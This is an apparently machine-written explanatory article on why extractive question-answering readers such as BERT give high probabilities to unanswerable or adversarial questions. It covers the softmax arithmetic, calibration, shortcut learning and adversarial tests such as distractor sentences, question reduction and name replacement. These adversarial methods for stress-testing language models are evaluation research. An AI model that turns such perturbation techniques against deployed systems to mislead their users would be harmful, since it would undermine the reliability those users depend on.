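# Overconfidence in extractive question answering: why readers give high-probability answers to unanswerable and adversarial questions, and how to detect it

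## How a span-prediction reader produces an answer and a probability

Extractive question answering is the task of answering a question by copying text from a given passage. A program that does this, called a *reader*, takes a question and a passage and returns a *span*, a continuous stretch of words with a start position and an end position, along with a probability for that span. Whoever runs the reader would like to show only the answers with high probabilities. But readers often give high probabilities to wrong answers, particularly when the passage contains no answer or when a sentence in it merely resembles one.

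An example from *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) is useful for following the whole process. The paper's dataset, SQuAD 2.0, mixes ordinary questions about Wikipedia paragraphs with questions that the paragraph doesn't answer. One paragraph, from the article "Endangered Species Act", lists the Migratory Bird Conservation Act of 1929, a 1937 treaty that banned the hunting of right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" is an *unanswerable question* because the paragraph never names the treaty. The paragraph does contain a *plausible answer*, "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which names a legal measure, as the question requires, but the wrong one.

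### From word scores to a span

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple version of the computation. Google researchers first trained the neural network, also called BERT, on a large body of unlabelled text and then adapted it to particular tasks. For question answering, they join the question and the passage into one sequence, with a marker between them. The network turns each word, or each piece of a rarer word, into a list of numbers called a vector. Every position can influence every other, so the vector for "Bald" depends on the question as well as on the neighbouring words.

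Adapting BERT to this task adds only two new vectors, one for starts and one for ends. The dot product of the start vector with a word's own vector gives that word's start score, s(i). The end vector gives an end score, e(j), in the same way. A span's score is the sum of the two:

score(i, j) = s(i) + e(j), where the end j does not come before the start i.

The reader returns the span with the highest score. To get probabilities, it applies a *softmax*, which exponentiates each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the results are positive and sum to 1. BERT applies one softmax to the start scores and another to the end scores, and training raises the probabilities of the correct start and end. Multiplying a start probability by an end probability gives exp(s(i) + e(j)) divided by a constant, so the span with the highest sum also has the highest product.

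This example uses invented scores for the treaty question. "Migratory" has a start score of 4, and the last word of the 1929 act's name has an end score of 3. "Bald" has a start score of 5, and the last word of the 1940 act's name has an end score of 4. Every other word scores too low to matter.

| Span | Score | Start probability × end probability | One softmax over valid spans |
|---|---|---|---|
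| "Bald Eagle Protection Act" | 5 + 4 = 9 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| From "Migratory" through to the end of "Bald Eagle Protection Act" | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| "Migratory Bird Conservation Act" | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| From "Bald" back to the end of the 1929 act's name (impossible) | 5 + 3 = 8 | 0.20 | excluded |

The reader returns "Bald Eagle Protection Act". Its probability is 0.53 or 0.67, depending on the method, although the scores are the same in both columns. The product assigns a fifth of the probability to an invalid span that ends before it begins.

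Both methods also give a good deal of probability to the second row, which merges two laws, because the reader scores starts and ends separately. In a real example from *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering*, Fajcik, Jon and Smrz (2020) gave a BERT reader a passage about the atomic bombs and asked it which one fell on Hiroshima. The top span, at 33.3%, began at "little boy" and ended at "fat man", the name of the Nagasaki bomb. The correct answer, "little boy" alone, came second at 32.15%. A common safeguard is to forbid spans longer than about 30 word pieces, but the merged span in the conservation passage has only 23 words, so this limit would probably not exclude it.

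*Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) explains that readers treat start and end as independent because listing every span takes too much computation. A passage of 300 words has 300 possible starts but 45,150 possible spans. *Learning Recurrent Span Representations for Extractive Question Answering* (2016) describes a reader that instead scores each span as a unit and applies one softmax to all of them, and reports that independence assumptions hurt accuracy. Fajcik and colleagues found that the two approaches often need similar computation in practice if the implementation is efficient. Training BERT on both objectives together slightly raised its share of exactly correct answers on SQuAD 1.1, the earlier version of the dataset, from 81.31% to 81.83%. Among 200 questions on which the two kinds of reader differed,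 the standard one had merged several candidate answers in only 10.

The list of candidate spans matters more to anyone using the probability. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, call the probability of the reader's top answer *MaxProb* and compute it over all spans in the passage. Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, instead apply the softmax to a short list, in one version only the ten best spans. Shortening the list always raises the top probability. With the invented scores above, keeping two valid spans instead of three raises the probability of "Bald Eagle Protection Act" from 0.67 to 0.73. A reported confidence of 0.9 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which spans the softmax included.

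### SQuAD 1.1 and the scoring of answers

Judging whether a probability is too high requires a rule for counting answers as correct. The usual rules come from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the original Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Crowdworkers read Wikipedia paragraphs, wrote up to five questions on each, and highlighted the answers in the text, producing 107,785 questions on 536 articles. Every question in the dataset, including version 1.1, which most later work uses, is supposed to have an answer in its passage. However, when additional workers answered the development and test questions, 2.6% of the questions were marked unanswerable by at least one of them. A reader could therefore do very well on SQuAD 1.1 without being able to decline to answer.

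*Exact match*, or EM, is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *F1* gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). For example, if the question is what the 1937 treaty prohibited and the reference is "hunting of right and gray whales", a reader that returns "the hunting of right and gray whales" scores 1 on both measures. A reader that returns "right and gray whales" scores 0 on EM, but its precision is 4/4 and its recall is 4/6, so its F1 is 0.8. If a question has several references, the highest score is used. The F1 for a dataset is the average over its questions.

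People also lose points under these rules. In the original paper, human answers scored 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1, and most mismatches came from including or leaving out inessential words. Systems improved quickly on the benchmark. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a system first passed a human F1 of 91.22 on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018, and the best score in 2020 was 95.38.

*Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (Ho, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared EM and F1 with human judgements of 1,288 answers from eight language models. On average, EM had a correlation of 0.22 with the human judgements and F1 had a correlation of 0.40, while the best language model used as a judge reached 0.85. These were generative models, which phrase answers in their own words and may write "93.5%" where the reference has "93.5". A span reader copies its answer from the passage, so it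 should have fewer such mismatches, but it can still miss an exact match by starting or ending the span in a different place from the reference. If a reader gives "right and gray whales" a probability of 0.9 and EM counts the answer as wrong, part of the reader's apparent overconfidence comes from EM's strict marking.

### Calibration

A reader is *calibrated* when its probabilities agree with how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, explain it with 100 predictions that each have a confidence of 0.8: about 80 of them should be correct. In general, for every value p between 0 and 1,

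P(the answer is correct, given that its confidence is p) = p.

Researchers can't check this at every p with a finite test, so they sort answers into bins by confidence and measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. *Expected calibration error* is the average of those gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

Suppose a reader answers 200 questions. It gives 100 of its answers a probability of 0.9, and 70 of those are right. It gives the other 100 a probability of 0.6, and 60 of those are right. The 0.6 answers are calibrated, but the 0.9 answers are 20 points too confident. Since each group is half of the total, the expected calibration error is half of 0.20, or 0.10. Suppose a second reader gives the same answers but assigns each a probability of 0.65. Its calibration error is zero because 130 of the 200 answers are right, but its confidence can't distinguish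 right answers from wrong ones because it is the same for all of them.

Si and colleagues saw a version of this in real readers when they used temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant before the softmax. On HotpotQA, a dataset the reader had not trained on, this cut the calibration error sharply but left every confidence between 0.1 and 0.5, with right and wrong answers mixed together. Kamath and colleagues point out that calibration concerns the absolute size of the probabilities, whereas a system that withholds its doubtful answers mostly needs right answers to rank above wrong ones. Both calibration and ranking are worth checking.

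Calibration errors can be very large before any correction. Si and colleagues tested a BERT reader on passages retrieved from Wikipedia. When its confidence came from the ten best spans of a single passage, it answered 34.1% of questions in the Natural Questions dataset correctly, with a calibration error of 48.2 points. With 100 candidate spans from ten passages, accuracy was 32.9% and the error was 27.1 points. The second setup also added a score for each passage, so the larger number of candidates may not explain the whole difference. In *Calibration of Machine Reading Systems at Scale*, Dhuliawala, Adolphs and colleagues (2022) measured an error of 37.1 points on a similar system.

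These figures don't hold for every neural network, so whether a given reader is overconfident has to be measured. Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were much worse calibrated than those of a decade earlier, mainly on image and document classification. But *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that some newer families are both highly accurate and well calibrated.

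### Two meanings of "over-confidence"

The literature uses "overconfidence" for two different faults. One is described in *Robust Reading Comprehension with Linguistic Constraints via Posterior Regularization* (Zhou, Huang and Zhu, 2019), which calls a reader "over-confident" when it keeps its answer after the meaning of the question has changed. In the paper's example, the passage names New York as the largest city in America since the 1790s. If the question asks about Canada instead of America, the reader still answers "New York". The paper contrasts this with "over-sensitivity", where the reader changes its answer even though the question has only been reworded, for example from "1790s" to "nineties of the 18th century".

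That definition does not involve the probability. An earlier and clearer name for the fault is *overstability*. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) used it for readers that cannot tell a sentence that answers the question from one that only shares words with it. *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese dataset, tests over-sensitivity and over-stability separately. From here on, overstability means keeping the same answer after a change of wording that changes the meaning, and *overconfidence* means giving answers a higher probability than the share of them that are correct.

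A reader can be overstable without being overconfident. "Bald Eagle Protection Act" is the right answer to a question about the name of the 1940 act, but a reader that returns the same span for the name of the 1937 treaty is overstable, whatever probability it attaches. If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.10, a simple threshold will catch the mistake, but if it stays at 0.95, the threshold won't help. Even then, overconfidence can be established only over many answers, because a perfectly calibrated reader is still wrong on one in twenty of the answers it gives at 0.95.

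*Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA* (Lee, Sung and colleagues, 2026) measured overconfidence in a LLaMA model with 8 billion parameters. Over 2,860 questions, the model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.575, and only 24.1% of the most confident tenth of its answers were correct. These results are only loosely comparable to those of span readers, because the model wrote answers from memory without the passage and its confidence was an average of word probabilities, which Lee and colleagues do not regard as an estimate of the chance of being right. A faulty prompt template also affected some of the answers.

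### What a score is supposed to detect

A user who asks for a confidence score may want to know whether the passage contains an answer, whether the reader's answer is right, or whether the input resembles the reader's training data. The conservation passage shows why Kamath and colleagues separate these questions.

Whether the passage contains an answer depends only on the question and the passage, so a person can label it once for all readers. For the treaty question the label is "no", so every span is wrong. A reader can also be wrong when the passage does contain the answer, as when it returns "1929" for the year the Bald Eagle Protection Act became law. A perfect detector of unanswerable questions would miss this error. To catch it, the score has to predict whether this reader's own answer is right, and the labels for that change with every new reader. This is also the score to use when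 deciding how many questions a system should attempt and how many errors to accept among them.

Resemblance to the training data is a poor substitute for either. The treaty question closely resembles the training data of a reader trained on Wikipedia paragraphs, since it is a short factual question about a Wikipedia paragraph. The same reader may correctly answer a question about a news article that is quite unlike its training data. Kamath and colleagues point out that readers get a fair share of unfamiliar examples right, so refusing all of them would be too cautious. MaxProb tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs, but in their experiments it did not fall enough to match the drop in accuracy.

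## Why the probability is high when the passage contains no answer

With the invented scores for the treaty question, the reader gave "Bald Eagle Protection Act" a probability of 0.67, although the paragraph never names the treaty. Researchers have offered several explanations for such high probabilities. The first follows from the arithmetic of the softmax and needs no experiment. The rest concern what readers learn during training, and researchers have tested some much more thoroughly than others.

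### The softmax compares spans only with one another

Suppose a reader scores the three spans in one passage 6, 2 and 1, and the three spans in another −1, −5 and −6.

| | Span scores | Exponentials | Sum | Probability of the top span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First passage | 6, 2, 1 | 403.4, 7.4, 2.7 | 413.5 | 0.976 |
| Second passage | −1, −5, −6 | 0.368, 0.007, 0.002 | 0.377 | 0.976 |

Every score for the second passage is 7 lower, yet its top span also gets 97.6%. Adding a constant c to every score multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and the factor cancels:

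exp(s + c) / Σ exp(s_k + c) = exp(c) · exp(s) / (exp(c) · Σ exp(s_k)) = exp(s) / Σ exp(s_k).

The softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. Low scores throughout a passage might be a sign that nothing in it fits the question, but the softmax gives that passage the same probabilities as one with higher scores and the same gaps. Temperature scaling doesn't fix this, because it divides all the scores by the same constant, so the two passages still have identical gaps.

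The 97.6% is best read as the probability that the span is right *if one of the candidate spans is right*. Multiplying it by the probability that the passage contains an answer gives the overall probability that the span is right. If only half of the passages contain an answer, 0.976 becomes 0.488. In SQuAD 1.1 the probability that the passage contains an answer is close to 1, so leaving it out makes almost no difference.

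Clark and Gardner (2017) met this problem in *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* when they ran a reader on several paragraphs and kept the span with the highest raw score. They hypothesised that softmax training lets all the scores for a paragraph shift up or down together, so scores from different paragraphs need not be comparable. On text from whole SQuAD articles, their standard reader's performance began to drop once it used more than two paragraphs. This fits the hypothesis, though other faults could have the same effect. On TriviaQA web documents, the standard reader improved as it used more text, so raw scores can partly reflect relevance even without training for it. Clark and Gardner also suggest that these shifts might explain why some of their revised training methods did worse than another, but they did not test this separately.

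The arithmetic doesn't explain why the top probability is high. If a reader gave all 45,150 spans in a 300-word passage the same score, each would have a probability of about 0.00002. A reader could therefore give a low-confidence answer by scoring many spans alike. For one span to reach 97.6%, it has to outscore all the others by a wide margin, and the reasons for that margin have to come from training.

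### Matching the answer type and nearby words

Clark and Gardner's second hypothesis is that a reader trained only on paragraphs with answers may become too confident in patterns that work only when an answer is sure to exist. They illustrate it with pairs of SQuAD paragraphs in which the reader scored a wrong span in one paragraph higher than the correct span in the other.

| Question | Correct span, lower score | Wrong span, higher score |
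|---|---|---|
| When is the Members Debate held? | "Immediately after Decision Time" | "1 March 1979", the date of a referendum |
| How many tree species are in the rainforest? | "1,100" | "1,160,000", an area of rainforest in square miles |
| Who was Warsz? | "nobleman" | "Maria Sklodowska-Curie", who was from Warsaw |

The referendum date looks more like an answer to "when" than the correct span does, and a personal name looks more like an answer to "who" than "nobleman" does. In the rainforest example, both spans are numbers in sentences about rainforest. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the error happens. They also can't separate the two hypotheses, since the wrong span could also win if all the scores in its paragraph are higher.

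Rajpurkar and colleagues identify SQuAD 1.1's guarantee that every passage contains an answer as a root cause. A reader trained on this dataset only has to pick the span most related to the question, without checking that the passage supports it. If a "when" question is guaranteed to have an answer in the passage and the passage contains only one date, that date is almost certainly right, and a probability near 1 is justified. The same probability is no longer justified when the passage may not contain an answer.

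Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, define the shortcut as choosing a span that matches the expected answer type and has words from the question nearby. One of their examples is the question of when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists several buildings with dates, and "1688-1692" is right beside the church's name, so a reader can find the answer without working out what the dates refer to. A simple reader they built on this rule scored 56.2 F1 on the SQuAD development set. Adding an input that marks which passage words also occur in the question raised a stronger network's F1 from 58.2 to 71.8.

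Weissenborn and colleagues' full system, FastQA, came close to the best published readers of the time. They checked its answers by hand and found that the shortcut covered 44 of 50 correct answers and accounted for 35 of 55 errors. These counts are only suggestive, because an answer can agree with the shortcut even if the network didn't use it. But *A Talker Ensemble* (2018), which describes a chatbot that used FastQA, reports that FastQA "often responds nonsensically" to off-topic text and attributes this to SQuAD's guarantee that every question has an answer in its passage.

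In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) ran a controlled test of whether training data causes models to rely on shortcuts. They built two datasets from several thousand SQuAD items, with an easy and a hard version of each item. They reworded the text by machine-translating it into other languages and back, so that in the hard versions the question and the answer sentence shared few words. In one dataset, the easy versions left out sentences with competing people, dates or places, so the question word alone was enough to find the answer. In the other, the easy versions kept the original answer sentence, so word overlap was enough.

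They then varied the share of easy questions in the training data. On the first dataset, an older reader called BiDAF scored 69 F1 on hard questions when trained only on hard questions, and 55 when 90% of the training questions were easy. BERT's score also fell. For the question "When did Luther graduate?", BiDAF trained only on hard questions matched "graduate" with receiving a master's degree and answered 1506. When more than 70% of the training questions were easy, it used only the word "when" and could not choose properly between 1506 and 1501, the year Luther entered university.

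Lai and colleagues also found that BERT reached 90% F1 on the easy training questions after 250 steps and on the hard ones after 350. When they switched off units in its last layer, it needed 96 active units to reach 91% on the easy questions and 384 on the hard ones. Readers trained on a mix of both kinds improved on the easy questions first, and when 90% of the mix was easy, the gap between their scores on easy and hard questions stayed wide. Lai and colleagues suspect that the few hard questions left unsolved have too little influence on the total loss to change what the reader has learned.

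Training on more hard questions may not fully remove a reader's reliance on shortcuts. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compared type matching and word matching with a third shortcut, taking the answer from the first sentence. When all three worked on every training question, BERT and a later variant, RoBERTa, relied most on position. They then trained BERT on 5,000 SQuAD questions and varied the share that a given shortcut could not solve. When the position shortcut failed on 70% of the training questions, it no longer gave any advantage. With word matching and type matching, at almost every proportion, readers still did better on the questions that the shortcut could solve.

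All of these questions had answers, and the experiments measured F1, not probability. Lewis and Fan (2019), in *Generative Question Answering*, propose that the usual training loss links shortcuts to high probabilities. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct span. At a probability of 0.976 the loss is 0.025, so once any clue makes the answer likely, learning to use the rest of the question reduces the loss very little. For example, one SQuAD question asks which Bond producer would not confirm that a film had been changed to accommodate the Mexican authorities. The passage names only one producer, so the reader can answer correctly without using the rest of the question.

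To test the argument, Lewis and Fan trained readers on sets of roughly 1,000 questions whose answer was the only number, date or person in the passage. They then tested them on passages that contained several of the same type. Two standard readers scored between 37 and 48 F1, about the same as the 39 to 46 scored by a baseline that never saw the question. Lewis and Fan's own model, which learns to predict every word of the question from the answer, scored between 62 and 73. The result supports their argument but doesn't isolate the cause, because their model differs from the standard readers in other ways besides its loss.

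The most direct evidence about confidence comes from *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018). They removed words from SQuAD questions one at a time, each time choosing a word with little influence on the reader, for as long as the answer stayed the same. In one passage, the Panthers practise at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question asks where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Without "Broncos", the question no longer identifies a team. The reader still answered "Stanford University", and the probabilities it gave the answer's start and end went from 0.90 and 0.89 to 0.92 and 0.88.

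The questions shrank to 2.27 words on average, while the reader's confidence fell only slightly. On a sample that the reader had answered correctly, shortening the questions reduced people's F1 from 80.6 to 31.7. The procedure searches for words the reader doesn't need, so the result shows that confidence can stay high without a meaningful question, but not how often this happens with real users' questions.

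Type matching also seems to persist after some training on unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained three readers on SQuAD 2.0 and found that roughly half of the readers' wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible answer a crowdworker had marked. People's wrong answers matched it about as often, so some of these spans must be tempting even to someone who has read the passage.

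### Overfitting towards extreme probabilities

Zhou and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to overfitting. They say a reader may lower its training loss by learning to produce low-entropy outputs. Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For three spans, it is 1.10 when all are equally likely and 0.13 in the worked example above, where one span has 97.6%. Zhou and colleagues took this explanation from earlier papers and did not test it separately. They use "over-confidence" to mean overstability, which the explanation accounts for less well than it does high probabilities.

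Guo and colleagues, in one of those earlier papers, describe the mechanism for classifiers in general. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its loss by raising its confidence. *Class Adaptive Network Calibration* (2022) adds that the loss can never reach its minimum, so training keeps pushing probabilities towards 0 and 1 even after the last training error is gone. This is compatible with Lewis and Fan's point about saturation. When a shortcut already answers a question, further training on it has only a weak effect, but that effect still tends to widen the top span's lead over the other spans.

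Guo and colleagues observed the effect in an image classifier. During part of training, its error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on the same images got worse, so the training that improved its accuracy also made its probabilities worse. They also found worse calibration in larger networks and in networks with less regularization (constraints on training that discourage overfitting), though they say they can't claim that either is the cause. Overconfidence evidently doesn't require a large model. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) shows mathematically that even logistic regression, a very simple classifier, can be overconfident at every confidence level.

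Evidence on fine-tuning, the step that adapts a pre-trained network such as BERT to a task, is mixed:

- Desai and Durrett (2020), in *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, found BERT and RoBERTa well calibrated on test data similar to their training data. Their three tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, detecting paraphrases and commonsense reasoning, and none of them involved extracting a span.
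- *Bag of Tricks for In-Distribution Calibration of Pretrained Transformers* (2023) cites earlier work in which pre-trained models gave overconfident outputs based on familiar keywords instead of the relations between words.
- *The Reliability Paradox* (2024) studied shortcuts and calibration together in classification tasks and disputes the assumption that a well-calibrated model is also a robust one. A model can have a low calibration error and still depend on shortcuts.
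- *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned six models on translation, mathematics and SQuAD, and tested 12 confidence scores on each. The scores became worse at ranking good outputs above bad ones in 112 of 216 cases and better in 104. Scores based on probabilities did tend to become overconfident. The models generated their answers, so the figures may not carry over to span readers.

Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always damage confidence, and good calibration on familiar, answerable questions is no protection against unanswerable ones.

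Feng and colleagues continued training their reader with an extra term that rewarded high entropy on the shortened questions. Afterwards, the shortest questions that preserved an answer averaged 4.97 words instead of 2.27, and accuracy on normal questions rose from 77.4% to 78.0%. So training can teach a reader to lower its confidence. This supports Feng and colleagues' simpler explanation, that ordinary training never teaches the reader to be unsure, at least as much as it supports overfitting. The benefit may be narrow, since a later paper on this kind of penalty is titled *Penalizing Confident Predictions on Largely Perturbed Inputs Does Not Improve Out-of-Distribution Generalization*.

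### Similar vectors for different words

Zhou and colleagues' other explanation is that networks give similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, such as "America" and "Canada". Replacing one with the other changes the question's representation only a little, so the span scores hardly change and the reader again returns "New York" as the largest city. They explain over-sensitivity by noting that phrases with the same meaning can have quite different representations.

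Similar vectors could plausibly cause these errors, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure the distance between vectors or relate it to errors. They found that a BERT reader with ordinary training fell from 82.7 F1 on original questions to 48.8 on examples with a change of meaning. That test included only examples that had an answer, so the drop shows that the reader picked wrong spans, but not what it does when no span is right. Adding outside knowledge about which words differ in meaning helped, but that doesn't show that similar vectors caused the errors.

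Even if the explanation is right, it covers only some unanswerable questions. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 from SQuAD 2.0 and found that 21% swapped a name, number or date for a different one and 20% used an antonym. In another 24%, the paragraph didn't imply any answer, as when a question asks who discovered a bacterium and the text says only that it caused the Black Death. The Broncos example also suggests a simpler explanation. If a reader gives the same answer with the team's name deleted, it is hardly using the name, so replacing the name might not change the answer either, however different the new name's vector is.

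### Telling the causes apart

The explanations make different predictions, which a builder can check using the reader's raw scores on a set of answerable and unanswerable questions.

Overfitting should also make the reader's confidence exceed its accuracy on held-out answerable questions. With more training, the held-out loss should rise while accuracy stays level or improves. If the reader is well calibrated on these questions but still gives a probability of 0.9 to spans in passages without an answer, overfitting is unlikely to be the main cause. The more likely cause is that every training question had an answer in its passage.

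The builder can compare the highest raw score in each passage between answerable and unanswerable questions. If these scores are clearly lower for unanswerable questions but the probabilities are not, the raw scores contain some information about missing answers that the softmax removes. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the overall level of the scores, so the builder needs to recheck the difference after retraining or on a new kind of text. If the raw scores are just as high for unanswerable questions, using them won't help, and the reader needs different training.

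If a reader relies on shortcuts, its confidence should depend on which spans the passage contains. Its answer to an unanswerable "when" question should get a much higher probability if the passage contains a date, and higher still if the date is near words from the question. Deleting a decisive word, such as a team's name, should make little difference.

Comparing different replacement words can test the word-vector explanation. If the reader keeps "New York" when "Canada" replaces "America" but lowers its score when an unrelated word such as "Tuesday" does, similar vectors could be responsible, particularly if the score falls further as the distance between the vectors grows over many such pairs. If "Tuesday" makes no difference either, the reader is probably ignoring that part of the question.

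## Testing a reader with distracting sentences and unanswerable questions

Telling these causes apart requires questions on which shortcuts lead to wrong answers, but shortcuts give the right answer on most SQuAD 1.1 questions. Researchers have made harder tests by adding a misleading sentence to the passage, altering the question, or paying people to write questions that the passage doesn't answer. Misleading sentences are a sensible place to start because the right answer is still in the passage, so any reader can be tested this way. Unanswerable questions are best left until last because they are fair only to a system that can decline to answer.

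### Adding a distractor sentence

In 2017 Jia and Liang tested readers by adding a *distractor sentence* to the end of a SQuAD passage. The sentence resembles the question but doesn't answer it, so the correct answer stays the same. For example, an ensemble of BiDAF readers correctly answered "John Elway" when asked for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. When the passage also contained "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", the ensemble answered "Jeff Dean".

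Jia and Liang's main method, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that have similar vectors. Here "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. The program chooses a fake answer of the same type as the real one, using a fixed list of 26 types. Here the fake answer is "Central Park".
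3. About 50 handwritten rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowdworkers each correct the sentence, and three others throw out versions that are ungrammatical or that conflict with the real answer.

AddSent then tries each remaining version on the reader and keeps the one that gives the worst result. A variant called AddOneSent picks a version at random, so it needs no access to the reader. AddAny ignores grammar. It starts with ten random common words and replaces them one at a time with other common words or words from the question, to lower the F1 expected under the reader's probabilities. The resulting text is gibberish, and finding it can take thousands of queries to the reader.

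The F1 scores below come from 1,000 SQuAD questions. Jia and Liang developed the tests using four of the sixteen readers and held out the other twelve to check that the results generalized.

| | Original passages | AddOneSent | AddSent | AddAny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sixteen readers, average | 75.4 | 46.6 | 36.4 | not tested |
| The four development readers, average | 75.7 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 6.7 |
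| People | 92.6 | 89.2 | 79.5 | not tested |

Much of the drop in people's scores on AddSent comes from how it is scored. It takes the worst result from up to five versions of a question, so an ordinary slip on any one of them lowers the score. AddOneSent uses one version, which makes it a fairer comparison between people and readers. People lost 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen readers lost almost 29.

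Jia and Liang also examined the questions that the four development readers answered exactly right without the added sentence and wrong with it. In 96.6% of these failures, the reader chose a span in the added sentence. People did so in 27.3% of their failures, which suggests that most human errors had nothing to do with the distractor. Among 100 failures that Jia and Liang checked by hand, only one distractor could pass as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

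With distractors added, the readers did better when the question repeated the passage's wording. Of the questions the BiDAF group still got right, 41.5% shared a four-word phrase with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it got wrong. The readers also did better on short questions, since changing one word of a short question leaves few words for the distractor to share with it. One would expect both patterns from readers that match words.

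The passage in this test always contains the right answer, so a reader only has to score it above the fake one. A good result therefore doesn't show that the reader can detect when an answer is missing. The result can also be misleading if the reader was trained on similar distractors. When Jia and Liang trained BiDAF on sentences from the first three steps of AddSent, its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4. They then moved the distractor to the start of the passage and used different fake answers. On this version, the retrained reader scored 39.2, only slightly above the ordinary reader's 34.3.

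*Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) attributes this failure to the distractor's position. In training, the distractor had always been the last sentence of the passage, so the reader learned to ignore last sentences. Inserting distractors at random positions removes that clue. Random placement also makes sense in testing, especially if the tester doesn't know the reader's training data.

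### Shortening the question

The "Broncos" example came from the word-deletion procedure of Feng and colleagues, which they call input reduction. Each step deletes the least important word, where a word's importance is the drop in the answer's probability when that word is missing:

importance(word) = P(answer | question) − P(answer | question without the word).

To avoid running the reader once per word, Feng and colleagues estimate this drop from the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the word's vector. They also try several deletions at each step to find the shortest question that still gets the same answer.

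According to one passage, Nikola Tesla spent money from John Jacob Astor IV on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the reader answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78. When Feng and colleagues cut the question to the single word "did", the reader gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

After the Broncos question was reduced to "Where did practice Super?", the reader still assigned "Stanford University" start and end probabilities of 0.93 and 0.90. Deleting "Where" cut them to 0.40 and 0.50. In this case, the reader's confidence depended much more on the word that indicates the type of answer than on the team's name.

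EM and F1 can't detect this fault because the procedure shortens the question without changing the reader's answer, so the reader scores the same on "did" as on the full question. The evidence has to come from the reader's probabilities and from human judgments. Feng and colleagues showed people a question shortened by this procedure beside a version with words deleted at random, and people preferred the first only 53.7% of the time.

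The test's results change when a reader improves. After the entropy training described earlier, the test shortened the Tesla question only to "spend Astor money on ?", and the reader's confidence in that version was 0.52. People's F1 on the shortened questions rose from 31.7 to 51.6. Feng and colleagues also repeated the test on copies of the original reader saved after each pass through the training data. The early copies gave similar results, which is evidence against late overfitting as the main cause.

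In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) object that questions like "did" look unnatural to people and that nobody has settled how a reader should respond to them. Input reduction is still useful for finding which words a reader ignores.

### Replacing a name in the question

Welbl and colleagues' own test keeps the question in ordinary English. They use "undersensitivity" for what is here called overstability. Their program replaces a name in the question with another name of the same kind, or a word with another of the same part of speech, and looks for a version that satisfies

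P(same answer | altered question) > P(same answer | original question).

At each step, the search tries a random selection of replacements, up to 256 in the larger searches, and continues from the five most promising. It stops as soon as it succeeds or after six rounds.

In one passage, the Spanish attack Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. When asked for the fort's new name, a BERT reader answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. When asked "What was Robert Oppenheimer renamed to after the Spanish attack?", it gave the same answer with a probability of 0.99, even though its training had included unanswerable questions.

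Replacing names succeeded on more than half of the questions that the reader had attempted. Replacing other words succeeded on up to 95%, but many of those successes don't count for much. Welbl and colleagues read 100 altered questions of each kind:

| | Names replaced | Other words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Passage gives a different answer or none | 84% | 51% |
| Question makes no sense | 5% | 24% |
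| Original answer is still right | 5% | 15% |
| Grammatical error | 6% | 10% |

Changing "annual" to "every year", for instance, doesn't change the meaning of a question about carriage fees, so the reader should give the same answer. Replacing names is a better test, even though it succeeds less often.

On the questions where the search succeeded, the reader's average probability rose from 72.9% for the original question to 78.2% for the altered one. Judging by the hand-checked sample, its answers to the altered questions were right at most 16% of the time, so it was very overconfident on them. But the search looks for questions that keep the probability high, so this gap is weak evidence of how the reader behaves on average.

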